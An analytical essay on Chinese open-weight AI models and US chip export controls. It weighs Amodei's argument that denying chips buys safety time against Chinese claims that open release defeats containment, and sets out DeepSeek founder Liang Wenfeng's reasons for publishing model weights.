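# Chinese open-weight AI models as an answer to US chip controls

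## Open weights, chip controls and the argument for denial

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips used to build and run artificial intelligence. Chinese companies have nonetheless produced strong AI models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and released them for anyone to download. Chinese officials and developers present these releases as an answer to the chip controls. Some American supporters of the controls argue that keeping chips from China gains time to make AI safe. Both positions raise the question of how much time a chip ban can gain if the companies under the ban give their models away.

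### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Krywko explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that during training, the model takes in vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights, until the model can predict text and eventually write it. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. The weights hold most of what a model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them has the model.

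Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Training and inference both take computing power, or compute, but a developer trains a given model once, while the compute needed for inference grows with the number of users. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had enough chips to train the model but too few to serve everyone who wanted it.

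American companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. People use these closed models through an app or a programming interface, and the company can monitor traffic, refuse requests and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that users can then run the model on their own computers, study it and modify it. A model the size of K3 requires a rack of expensive hardware, but cloud companies have plenty of it.

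Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, and some Chinese developers do. After release, the developer can no longer monitor users or cut them off, and a user with some skill can train the refusals away. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for such weaknesses. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 somewhat harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that safeguards on any open-weight model "can be circumvented when self-hosted".

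Chinese texts usually call these models "open source" (开源), and Xi Jinping used the phrase at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2026. A fully open-source release would include, besides the weights, enough code and information for outsiders to study how the model was made, though researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process that covers. Many open-weight developers keep their training data and code private. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist whom Krywko interviewed, warns that a company adopting such a model may therefore not know what is in it.

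The practice of releasing open-weight models began outside China. Meta popularised it with Llama in 2023, and many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama. OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight models too, but hold back their most capable ones.

### Four years of chip rules

Before 2018, American policy let firms throughout the chip supply chain sell a range of products in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The present controls date from 7 October 2022. That day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, restricted advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, according to WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024).

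BIS then revised the controls repeatedly to close gaps. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could not sell its H100 to China but could at first sell the H800. BIS closed that gap with a package of rules in October 2023, which took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia could still sell the H20, a chip weaker at training and better at inference. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes the limits BIS added in December 2024 on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, and on foreign exports of chipmaking tools that contain American technology.

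The Biden administration's last and most ambitious move was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put some model weights under export control. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule's stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and firms that accept safety and security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

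The US government halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a stronger chip, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. For chips up to roughly the H200's class, officials now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal, as they still do for more powerful chips. Exports of the less powerful chips must not delay deliveries to American customers, shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent American laboratory must check every shipment. The licensed chips were still not moving in mid-September 2026,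 according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

Chinese companies could, however, rent time on chips in Thailand or Malaysia instead of owning them. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a firm headquartered in China, wherever it operates, but the guidance did little to restrict rental. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that, as a result of the long gap after the Diffusion Rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

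The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts the rental of computing power. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will supply "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, the unit in which the rules rate chips. The January rule has a ceiling of 21,000 points per chip, so around 570 chips at that ceiling would reach the threshold. Data centres already serving Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies may still rent compute for their recommendation systems.

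The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights. It is unclear how strictly Washington will enforce these measures. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported on 25 November that Beijing was waiting to find out before deciding on any retaliation.

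The main Chinese releases fall across this history as follows.

| Model and developer | Release | US chip rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba), first open weights | August 2023 | Ban on the H100; H800 legal |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Ban on the H100 and H800; H20 legal |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | As for V3 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | H20 sales halted in April, allowed again in July |
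| DeepSeek V4 | 2026 | H200 class open to licence applications |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | As for DeepSeek V4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Mid-July 2026, weights promised by 27 July | As for DeepSeek V4 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | By October 2026 | As for DeepSeek V4; limit on rented compute still to come |

The right-hand column does not show which chips trained a model, since a developer can keep using chips it bought years earlier. DeepSeek is the best-known case. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, relays a report that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Any H100s among them must have been smuggled. The H800s probably arrived before the 2023 ban, and the H20s were legal.

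### How denial is supposed to gain time

Amodei is also the person who has set out most fully why keeping chips from China might make AI safer. He runs Anthropic, the American company behind the closed model Claude, so he has a commercial interest in holding Chinese rivals back, and a reader should keep that in mind. Pieced together from two of his essays, the argument has four premises:

1. Chips limit how capable a country's AI can become.
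2. Denying chips to China therefore preserves or widens the lead of the United States and its allies.
3. A country with a lead can develop powerful AI more slowly and carefully without being overtaken.
4. Companies and governments will use the time for alignment, meaning the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and for defences against misuse.

The first two come from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Amodei published in January 2025, days after R1 appeared. He was responding to the many people who had concluded from DeepSeek's low training costs that chips no longer mattered much. He cited the scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers spend more compute on training them. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods reduce the cost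 of a given level of ability, by his guess about fourfold a year, but companies spend the savings on stronger models. He estimated that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with this trend. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to still require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

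The second premise then depends on quantity. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, he wrote, but hardly a hundred billion dollars' worth, and China's own chips would not rival American ones any time soon. The claim is about "well-enforced" controls, and the chronology above largely lists things the controls did not yet cover. Four years of experience with leaky rules therefore can't clearly confirm or refute it.

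In the 2025 essay, Amodei wanted the lead in order to keep China from military dominance, and he raised the possibility that AI systems that help build better AI systems could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He did not mention using the lead to gain time for alignment.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a long 2026 essay by Amodei, makes a mainly political case for denial: chips are "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", and selling them to the Chinese Communist Party would help it build a totalitarian state. Amodei also takes up the worry that nobody can risk slowing down. He thinks stopping is hopeless because authoritarian countries would carry on even if companies in democracies paused by agreement or by law, but he sees room for "a slight moderation". In his view, denying chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies for a few years gives democracies "a buffer that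 they can 'spend' on building powerful AI more carefully". Common rules would then restrain the race between companies inside the democracies.

So someone does hold the third and fourth premises, but the two call for different uses of the lead. A laboratory that uses a month for extra testing does not extend its advantage during that month. Amodei argues that democracies should use only the part of their lead they can spare and still move "fast enough to comfortably beat the autocracies". His argument therefore depends on the size of the lead, and a lead of a few months leaves little time for extra testing.

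The fourth premise looks the weakest on Amodei's own evidence. Export rules don't oblige American companies to use the time well. He writes that policymakers in Washington have largely rejected both chip controls and AI regulation because of the money at stake. He also expects pressure on existing safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output useful for biological weapons. In some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of inference, which a competitor can save by not running them.

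BIS justifies the November rule by the danger that advanced models will support hostile military and intelligence work, from weapons of mass destruction to cyber-espionage. The January rule refers to keeping America's technological superiority. Neither justification depends on the argument about buying time for alignment, so someone could reject that argument and still support both rules.

### What open release puts in question

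The first premise still holds for training, because publishing weights does not create chips, but it is weaker for the use of models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that an open release lets a developer draw on all the compute that other companies have built up. A cloud provider in America or Europe can download K3, run it on chips it bought legally, and sell access to its customers. The November rule covers compute supplied to or for companies based in China, which such a provider does not supply.

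The problem with the second premise is that "lead" does not distinguish a lead over Chinese laboratories from preparation time, the interval before a frontier capability becomes available to anyone without safeguards. The two can differ a great deal when Chinese laboratories keep their models closed, but when they publish their best work, preparation time can be no longer than the lead. NIST rated GLM-5.2 level with an American model about six months older, and the gap was smaller in cyber skills. Denial may still help, since anything that slows the Chinese laboratories also delays what they publish. But the end of the preparation time is now a worse event, because everyone with enough hardware gains the capability, not just one rival state.

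This also bears on the third premise. An American company that holds a model back for three months of tests can still find and fix its faults, but it cannot stop a published model from reaching the same abilities in the meantime. A longer delay gives the published model more time to catch up.

Open release does the most damage to the fourth premise, but only to the half about defence against misuse, because a weaker model appearing online does not set back alignment research on a closed frontier model. Amodei considers biological weapons the most serious way at present that individuals or small groups might use AI for mass destruction. He lists three kinds of defence: safeguards on the models, legal requirements, and outside measures such as disease monitoring, faster vaccines and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He expects little from the outside measures for now, because a pathogen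 spreads by itself while people have to organise detection and vaccination. He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He concludes that "preventative safeguards" will be the main line of defence. His examples are trained refusals and classifiers, but a classifier protects only as long as the people running the model leave it on, and someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it. To defend against that person, any time that chip denial gains has to go into the outside measures, from which Amodei expects only limited protection unless new technology tips the balance in biology towards defence.

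## The Chinese case that open release defeats containment

Chinese officials, state media and scholars mostly welcome the fact that nobody can take back published weights. Between them, they argue that containment failed and sped up Chinese innovation, and that sanctions cannot work on weights already in circulation. They say closed American models keep poorer countries as passive buyers, while open models give everyone a shared starting point. They also say that openness is a public good, which China supplies, and that American talk about security protects a monopoly.

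President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang talk about sharing and fairness. In the two conference speeches that set out Beijing's position, neither claimed that the chip controls had failed. That claim comes from state newspapers and the scholars they interview. The Ministry of Commerce mostly makes accusations of monopoly. An editorial in the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the People's Daily group, can make stronger claims than a minister would, so it is weaker evidence of what the leadership thinks.

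### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

The case took shape around DeepSeek. *DeepSeek reflects China's vision for inclusive growth* (Zhang, 2025) set out an early version in May, four months after R1 appeared. Zhang Weiwei works at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. Zhang praised R1 for matching leading American models at a fraction of the cost, for a licence that let anyone use, change or sell it, and for breaking the belief that only America had the compute and capital to lead. Zhang thought start-ups and researchers no longer needed huge computing resources to build competitive applications. Zhang also criticised export controls as unfair, writing that dominant players who use them to shut others out "undermine the very spirit of progress".

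Li Qiang opened the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) quotes his warning that technological monopolies, controls and blockage would make AI "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises". *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports that he called this an "exclusive game". Bloomberg's *China Premier Warns of AI ‘Monopoly’ as US Effort Quickens* (2025) reports that Li named no country, but spoke days after President Trump had published a plan to cement American dominance in AI. Li also called the short supply of computing power and chips a bottleneck, an early official admission that chips were scarce.

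Li said in the speech that AI should serve as a global public good, according to the official summary, which Geopolitechs (2025) translated along with the Global AI Governance Action Plan released the same day. The plan's clause on open source calls for cross-border developer communities, shared documentation and safety standards for open-source communities. It supports the free flow only of "non-sensitive technical resources", so it does not commit Beijing to opening everything.

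A year later, Global Times' *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026), an editorial on Kimi K3, recalled that many in the West had attributed DeepSeek's success to luck. It said that after GLM-5.2 in June and K3 in July, the world had come to recognise a capacity for "sustainable innovation". A run of strong models from several companies is better evidence of that capacity than one surprise. Like Zhang with R1, the editorial counted openness and low cost as K3's greatest strengths. But it also presented K3 as the largest open model in the world. A model of that size takes a lot of hardware to run, whereas Zhang had praised DeepSeek for reducing the need for compute.

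Between 2025 and late 2026, the Chinese answer to missing chips shifted from cheaper training to Chinese chips, with open software to make them usable. *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* (2026), a long Global Times feature of 12 November, asks why China is opening its technology while America tightens its chip limits. Sun Chenghao, a researcher on security and strategy at Tsinghua University, told the paper that China was moving from coping with pressure on foreign supplies to building a computing system with several technical routes and sources.

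### Xi's four points

Xi made his first in-person appearance at the conference on 17 July 2026, the week K3 came out. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, offered four "observations". He first urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Second, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse of AI and keep it "always under human control", and he also called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". Third, he said AI should not erode the diversity of the world's civilisations. Fourth, he said countries should agree on common rules, with an important role for the United Nations, and help the Global South build its own capacity.

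Xi did not mention chips or export controls, and he named the United States only as the home of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the idea of artificial intelligence originated. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The speech supports the claims about fairness and public goods and hints at the one about monopoly, but Xi did not say whether containment had failed or whether anyone can withdraw a published model.

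The specialists in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum run by Stanford's DigiChina project, were most interested in the point about security. Xi had spoken of measures "to forestall loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that this was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. She was not sure he meant it as alignment researchers do, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group linked the new emphasis to China's progress. Officials regarded the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and they talk about it more now that the models are approaching the frontier.

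Xi's first two points are hard to satisfy together. A developer has little control over a model once its weights are out, so Beijing's checks have to come before release. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Beijing to move toward more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Xi did not explain how openness and control fit together.

He also announced the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year earlier (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). WAICO is based in Shanghai and has 29 member countries, according to Zheng's *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (2026). Schaefer thinks it is a more attractive offer than China's earlier attempts at such bodies, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before being convinced.

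### Containment as a spur

The Global Times made the boldest claim about the controls when it wrote that Western containment has not stifled China and has "accelerated the rapid construction of a domestic innovation chain".

The paper's November feature contains the most detailed example of how scarcity could have this effect. A model runs as a long series of basic operations, each of which needs a small program, called an operator or kernel, that suits the chip. Poor kernels waste much of a chip's computing power. Li Yuxuan, a chief scientist at the AI company ModelBest, told Global Times that Chinese chips had long had this problem because the software around the hardware was unfinished. Researchers from ModelBest and Tsinghua therefore had an AI system repeatedly write kernels, time them on the chip and rewrite them. Li says the method cuts the work of fitting a model to a new chip from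 months to days. At the end of October their system, ForgeKernel, led three hardware rankings for Huawei's chips and one for Nvidia's, and the team published it as open source.

A country short of Nvidia chips has good reason to get more performance out of Huawei's, so the story is plausible. But the feature also mentions that foreign companies and laboratories have long used AI to optimise code, and a tool that tops an Nvidia ranking would be worth building even without an embargo.

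Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University, is more careful. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an August interview, Cai argued that the controls had failed to keep Chinese models from approaching the frontier, but added that K3 trails the strongest closed American models, according to its own technical report. Cai said that a forcing effect, in which further pressure makes Chinese AI stronger, "is possible, but it is not automatic". Cai expects higher costs in the short term, a push towards domestic substitutes in the medium term, and possibly a reshaped technology ecosystem in the long term. If Chinese companies only duplicate each other's work or settle for inferior substitutes, outside pressure "may instead entrench the technology gap".

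I'd separate, as Cai does, two things that the editorial runs together.

 

GLM-5.2 and K3 are good evidence that the controls did not stifle Chinese developers. Showing that the controls accelerated them would require comparing the real China with one that could buy chips freely, and none of these authors makes that comparison. The Global Times editors concede that the United States keeps significant advantages in closed frontier models, chips, talent and commercialisation. They also worry that talk of China defeating America could serve as a pretext for tighter chip embargoes.

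### Passive buyers and a shared starting point

Zuo Dengji (2026) sharpened Li Qiang's warning in *中国开源AI正在改写全球算力逻辑* ("China's open-source AI is rewriting the global logic of computing power"), written for Sanlihe, a commentary studio whose work appears on the state portal China.com.cn. The "logic" in the title refers partly to investors' reasoning. American companies have put trillions of dollars into AI infrastructure, and Zuo asks what those investments are worth if a Chinese model offers a workable alternative.

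Zuo writes that the United States has tried to lock in a monopoly and reduce developing countries to passive consumers of "black box AI" by restricting chip exports, closing its models and limiting access. Zuo attributes American panic to losing control of technology, the market and the rules. The Chinese term Zuo uses for loss of control, 失控, is the same one Xi had used five days earlier for the risk of AI escaping human control.

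*Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026), an editorial in China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, contrasts two philosophies. In the American one, a few gatekeepers decide who gets frontier capabilities and at what price, while the Chinese one is "more inclusive". China Daily puts K3's cost at a fifth to a third of that of comparable American models, but Zuo puts it at about three-fifths (40% lower).

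The argument depends more on control than on price. A company that runs a closed model can refuse service to a suspected criminal, but also to a university, a ministry or a whole country. A government that has downloaded the weights keeps its copy whatever Washington or the developer later decides, and can adapt the model to its own languages and needs without asking permission. This gives some substance to the Global Times phrase "a shared starting point for developers worldwide". The case for safeguards does not answer this argument, because closed-model safeguards work by keeping control with the provider.

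Developers who start from the same open models still have unequal access to hardware. In October 2026, 47 university teachers from 34 countries spent two weeks in Beijing learning to build and run AI computing systems. Zhu Qigang, whose team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence works on open-source engineering, told Global Times that a shortage of compute was still the teachers' worst problem. Some had no equipment, and others could not count on having compute once they got home. Zhu said that a system only a few large laboratories can run hardly counts as inclusive. Zhu's team plans to offer more compute online, put some universities in touch with Chinese chip suppliers, and develop lighter models for places with little money or power.

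Countries that adopt Chinese AI could also end up depending on China instead of America. Cai told Guancha.cn that this must not happen, and that China should become one option among several. Schaefer sees the popularity of Chinese models as a rare chance for Beijing to cultivate that dependence. Open weights limit it somewhat, since a downloaded model keeps working, but a country that also uses Chinese chips and cloud services has no such guarantee. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's offers are probably persuasive in countries without frontier laboratories, which make up most of the world, but doubts that Beijing would put its promises of equality ahead of its political preferences.

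### Weights that nobody can recall

Chen Jing, vice president of a Chinese think tank on technology and strategy, argues that a government trying to reverse this spread would have little to seize. In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, a Global Times investigation (Gao and Huang, 2026), Chen calls open source "decentralized, irreversible and broadly accessible" and says this makes hard sanctions "technically unworkable, legally questionable and politically unprofitable".

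Someone has to make, ship and install a chip, and a licensing office can intervene along the way. Model weights are files, so once people in many countries hold copies, a ban in one country doesn't affect copies in the others. The MIT licence, which according to Zheng covers the leading Chinese models, also allows every holder to pass the model on. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an August commentary in China Daily, likewise argues that governments can restrict chips and manufacturing equipment, but that openly shared algorithms "are far more difficult to contain".

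That contrast also shows the limit of Chen's argument, which applies to sanctions on models but not to sanctions on chips. Even for models, "unworkable" is too strong. Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues told Gao and Huang that Washington was trying to create a climate in which companies "dare not use, do not want to use and cannot publicly use" Chinese models. Cai lists other ways to discourage use, including procurement rules, putting developers on a trade blacklist, and limits on American companies that host the models. These measures would not erase existing copies, but such soft pressure would probably deter respectable users first, because a business that wants to rent K3 from an American cloud provider depends on a company that has to obey American law, while a determined individual with a private server does not.

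Chen offers the irreversibility of open release as a reason why sanctions fail, but people who worry about proliferation could cite it as a reason not to publish. If Washington cannot recall a model, Moonshot and Beijing can't either. When a developer learns after release that its model gives real help with cyberattacks or weapons, it can warn people and improve the next version, but the old one stays in circulation.

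### A public good from China

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can stop others from using it. Published weights fit that definition unusually well, but the compute needed to run them does not, because chip capacity used for one person's requests is unavailable to others, and the chip's owner can refuse access to anyone.

Some Chinese authors nevertheless want to extend the idea to compute. A white paper from Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions, described in the Global Times feature, proposes treating models, computing power and training text as global digital public goods. The proposal is meant for countries that find AI out of reach, unaffordable or beyond their control. For those that cannot build large data centres, it suggests flexible computing services and small prefabricated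 computing stations.

Xi uses the term "international public goods" more narrowly. Those he listed in Shanghai are diplomatic: two initiatives, a UN resolution, an action plan for capacity building, and WAICO. He also made promises for the next five years, including 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand welcomed all this, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. As the host's summary of its guests' speeches, it probably gives little space to any doubts they raised.

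Xi's list includes no models. A state can promise training places, but Moonshot decides, at least formally, whether to publish its next model. Schaefer notes that the rising cost of training makes closed models more tempting for Chinese companies, and Arcesati mentions reports that Beijing may restrict access to some open models. So the claim that China supplies a public good holds for the weights already released, but nobody in these texts guarantees future releases.

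If Chinese open models are a public good, rivals can use them too. A commerce ministry spokesperson presented this as a benefit in September, pointing out that the models are available to American companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The August commentary in China Daily was less comfortable with it, warning that "openness creates influence, but it also creates opportunities for competitors." American technology companies, it argued, have more compute and larger cloud businesses, and can build Chinese advances into their own products and sell them on an enormous scale.

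### Security and monopoly

China Daily accuses America's closed laboratories of "regulatory capture", or steering public rules to private advantage. It says OpenAI and Anthropic have spent years calling their models too dangerous to publish, and now want the government to frighten customers away from the alternative. It mainly cites a post by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI. Ball called K3 "a very good model" and said its performance could not be explained away by distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He urged the government to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models through informal guidance that spreads fear, uncertainty and doubt. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, also concluded that the closed laboratories wanted the government to remove their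 competition.

The post is awkward for anyone who defends such measures on safety grounds, because it recommends spreading doubt as a tactic. But it concerns the use of Chinese models in America and isn't evidence of why Washington restricts chips. A company can also profit from a justified rule. Motives therefore can't settle whether open release is dangerous, and Wang's team doesn't address that question when it dismisses foreign security tests of Chinese models as a typical tactic.

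In July, when senior US officials threatened sanctions over distillation, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the threats "typical acts of AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. In September the ministry said the distillation accusations were part of a pursuit of "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly".

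At least one US decision fits this picture badly. According to a commentary in China Daily, US officials met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early August to settle a voluntary framework for AI, and exempted Chinese open-weight models from its safety tests. The commentary treats the exemption as an admission that the models have become too important to ignore. The exemption left American companies free to build on them, which a government serving the interests of the closed laboratories would not choose. It is also a strange result for anyone worried about proliferation, because nobody can withdraw the exempted models later.

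### If the controls failed, why lift them?

Beijing's strong opposition to new chip controls suggests that the existing ones have not failed. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS announced its November rule on rented computing power, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion, according to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as suddenly squeezed by the rule and by American companies' efforts to stop distillation.

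The ministries avoid the contradiction by not basing their case on the controls' failure. The commerce spokesperson objected that Washington had stretched the idea of national security, interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and disrupted the semiconductor supply chain. These objections apply whether or not the controls work. But the contradiction remains for the editorial writers, who do claim that the controls failed.

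Cai's answer helps them more. Models can approach the frontier despite the controls, but the controls make developing them much harder, and lifting the controls would remove that difficulty. Cai also observes that the capabilities of large models "diffuse readily", whereas chips and compute remain scarce. Open release lets foreign companies run Chinese models on their own chips, but it gives Moonshot no chips to serve its own customers. Zuo announces a new logic of computing power, but the same commentary reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for lack of compute.

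Chinese authors could also argue that chip controls hurt third countries. The white paper offers poorer countries computing services as well as models, but China has less compute to share while it is short of chips. The November rule also imposes licence requirements for Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which include countries that Beijing says it wants to help. American supporters of the rule would reply that it is aimed at Chinese companies' use of data centres there, but it could also delay chips for local universities.

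These answers remove the contradiction, but only by giving up the boldest version of the first claim. Controls that raise costs, ration use and force a slow change to domestic suppliers are doing much of what their supporters hoped for. Chinese analysts have recently said as much. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and gave the cost of large training clusters as a reason. Xiang expects China to do as well as the US or better at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Ma Jihua, another industry analyst, thinks a long halt in Nvidia shipments would speed up the move to Chinese chips.

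Whether that benefits Washington overall depends a lot on timing. In Cai's sequence, the harm to China comes first and any benefit comes years later. People who expect the decisive advances in AI within a year or two, as Amodei did in 2025, will care mostly about the early harm, while those who expect them in the 2030s have to account for a China that by then makes its own chips and no longer needs American ones.

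## Why Chinese developers release their weights when chips are scarce

Chinese commentary tends to present releasing model weights as part of the answer to the chip controls, though a company short of chips might be expected to guard the few strong models it manages to train. In *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Wu (2025) credits DeepSeek with training and running its models so cheaply that it broke the blockade on high-end compute, and with publishing them so that any industry could run AI for itself. Wu calls part of this approach 以软补硬, using software to make up for hardware.

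The developers' own explanations are more ordinary. They talk about recruitment, reputation and business, and they mostly treat chips as a separate problem.

### What Liang Wenfeng has said

In July 2024, half a year before R1 came out, a Chinese business journalist asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, how the company could protect itself if it gave its inventions away. In the translation published as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he answered that secrecy gives only temporary protection, since it hadn't stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned along the way. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and engineers enjoyed seeing other people build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and said that it earned DeepSeek respect and attracted people to the company.

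When the journalist asked separately about raising money, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. He did not connect the bans with his reasons for publishing.

A much longer statement comes from a leaked transcript of an online meeting with investors in May 2026, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("Full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"). DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but Fortune (2026) reports that Liang suspended a later funding round partly out of frustration at online reports of his remarks to investors. The meeting therefore very probably took place, though the transcript's wording may be wrong in places.

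According to the transcript, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's vision requires open source and keeps the staff together. He called a stable team the company's one essential interest. He also said that a competitor, whose name is redacted, publishes its models too, but that its openness feels forced.

Liang also argued that AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, and that others would find ways to stop any company that tried to keep so large a market for itself. In his view, a firm that wants 5% of world output will lose to one that is content with 1%. He described giving models away as a form of restraint that improves DeepSeek's chances of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects to do everything people can do.

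Investors wanted to know how a company sells something that anyone can download. DeepSeek sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to its servers. Liang said he sets the price so that a new server pays for itself in about ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit. Suppose a job costs DeepSeek 1 yuan to run and it charges 6 or 7. A rival that downloads the same model but runs it inefficiently, at a cost of 20 yuan, cannot compete. If DeepSeek charged 100 yuan, the rival could undercut it. Publishing the weights therefore limits how much DeepSeek can charge, but by Liang's account he never wanted to charge more than that.

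The figures are at least consistent with DeepSeek's earlier statements. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts the company's own calculation, from February 2025, that an average day's API use of R1 was worth $562,027, at a profit margin of 545%. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company installs a downloaded model on its own machines, because the licence is free. In the Q&A translated by The Low Down (2026), Liang treated API sales as a fallback that could support a listed company if technical progress stopped.

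In the transcript, Liang called computing resources the main gap with American laboratories and attributed differences in talent and model quality to it. But he linked the shortage to low costs rather than to openness. He wanted models that people could afford while China was short of compute, and a more efficient design would let DeepSeek train a larger model on the chips it had. Stanford HAI similarly links the shortage to efficiency, saying that Chinese developers favour designs that save compute by using only part of the model for each piece of text.

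Wu's two achievements, efficiency and openness, probably have different causes. Scarcity explains the efficiency well, but Liang's reasons for publishing would make just as much sense at a company with all the chips it wanted. Liang has an incentive to present openness as a free choice while he is seeking money, but he gave similar reasons in 2024, when he had no plans to raise any.

### The other laboratories

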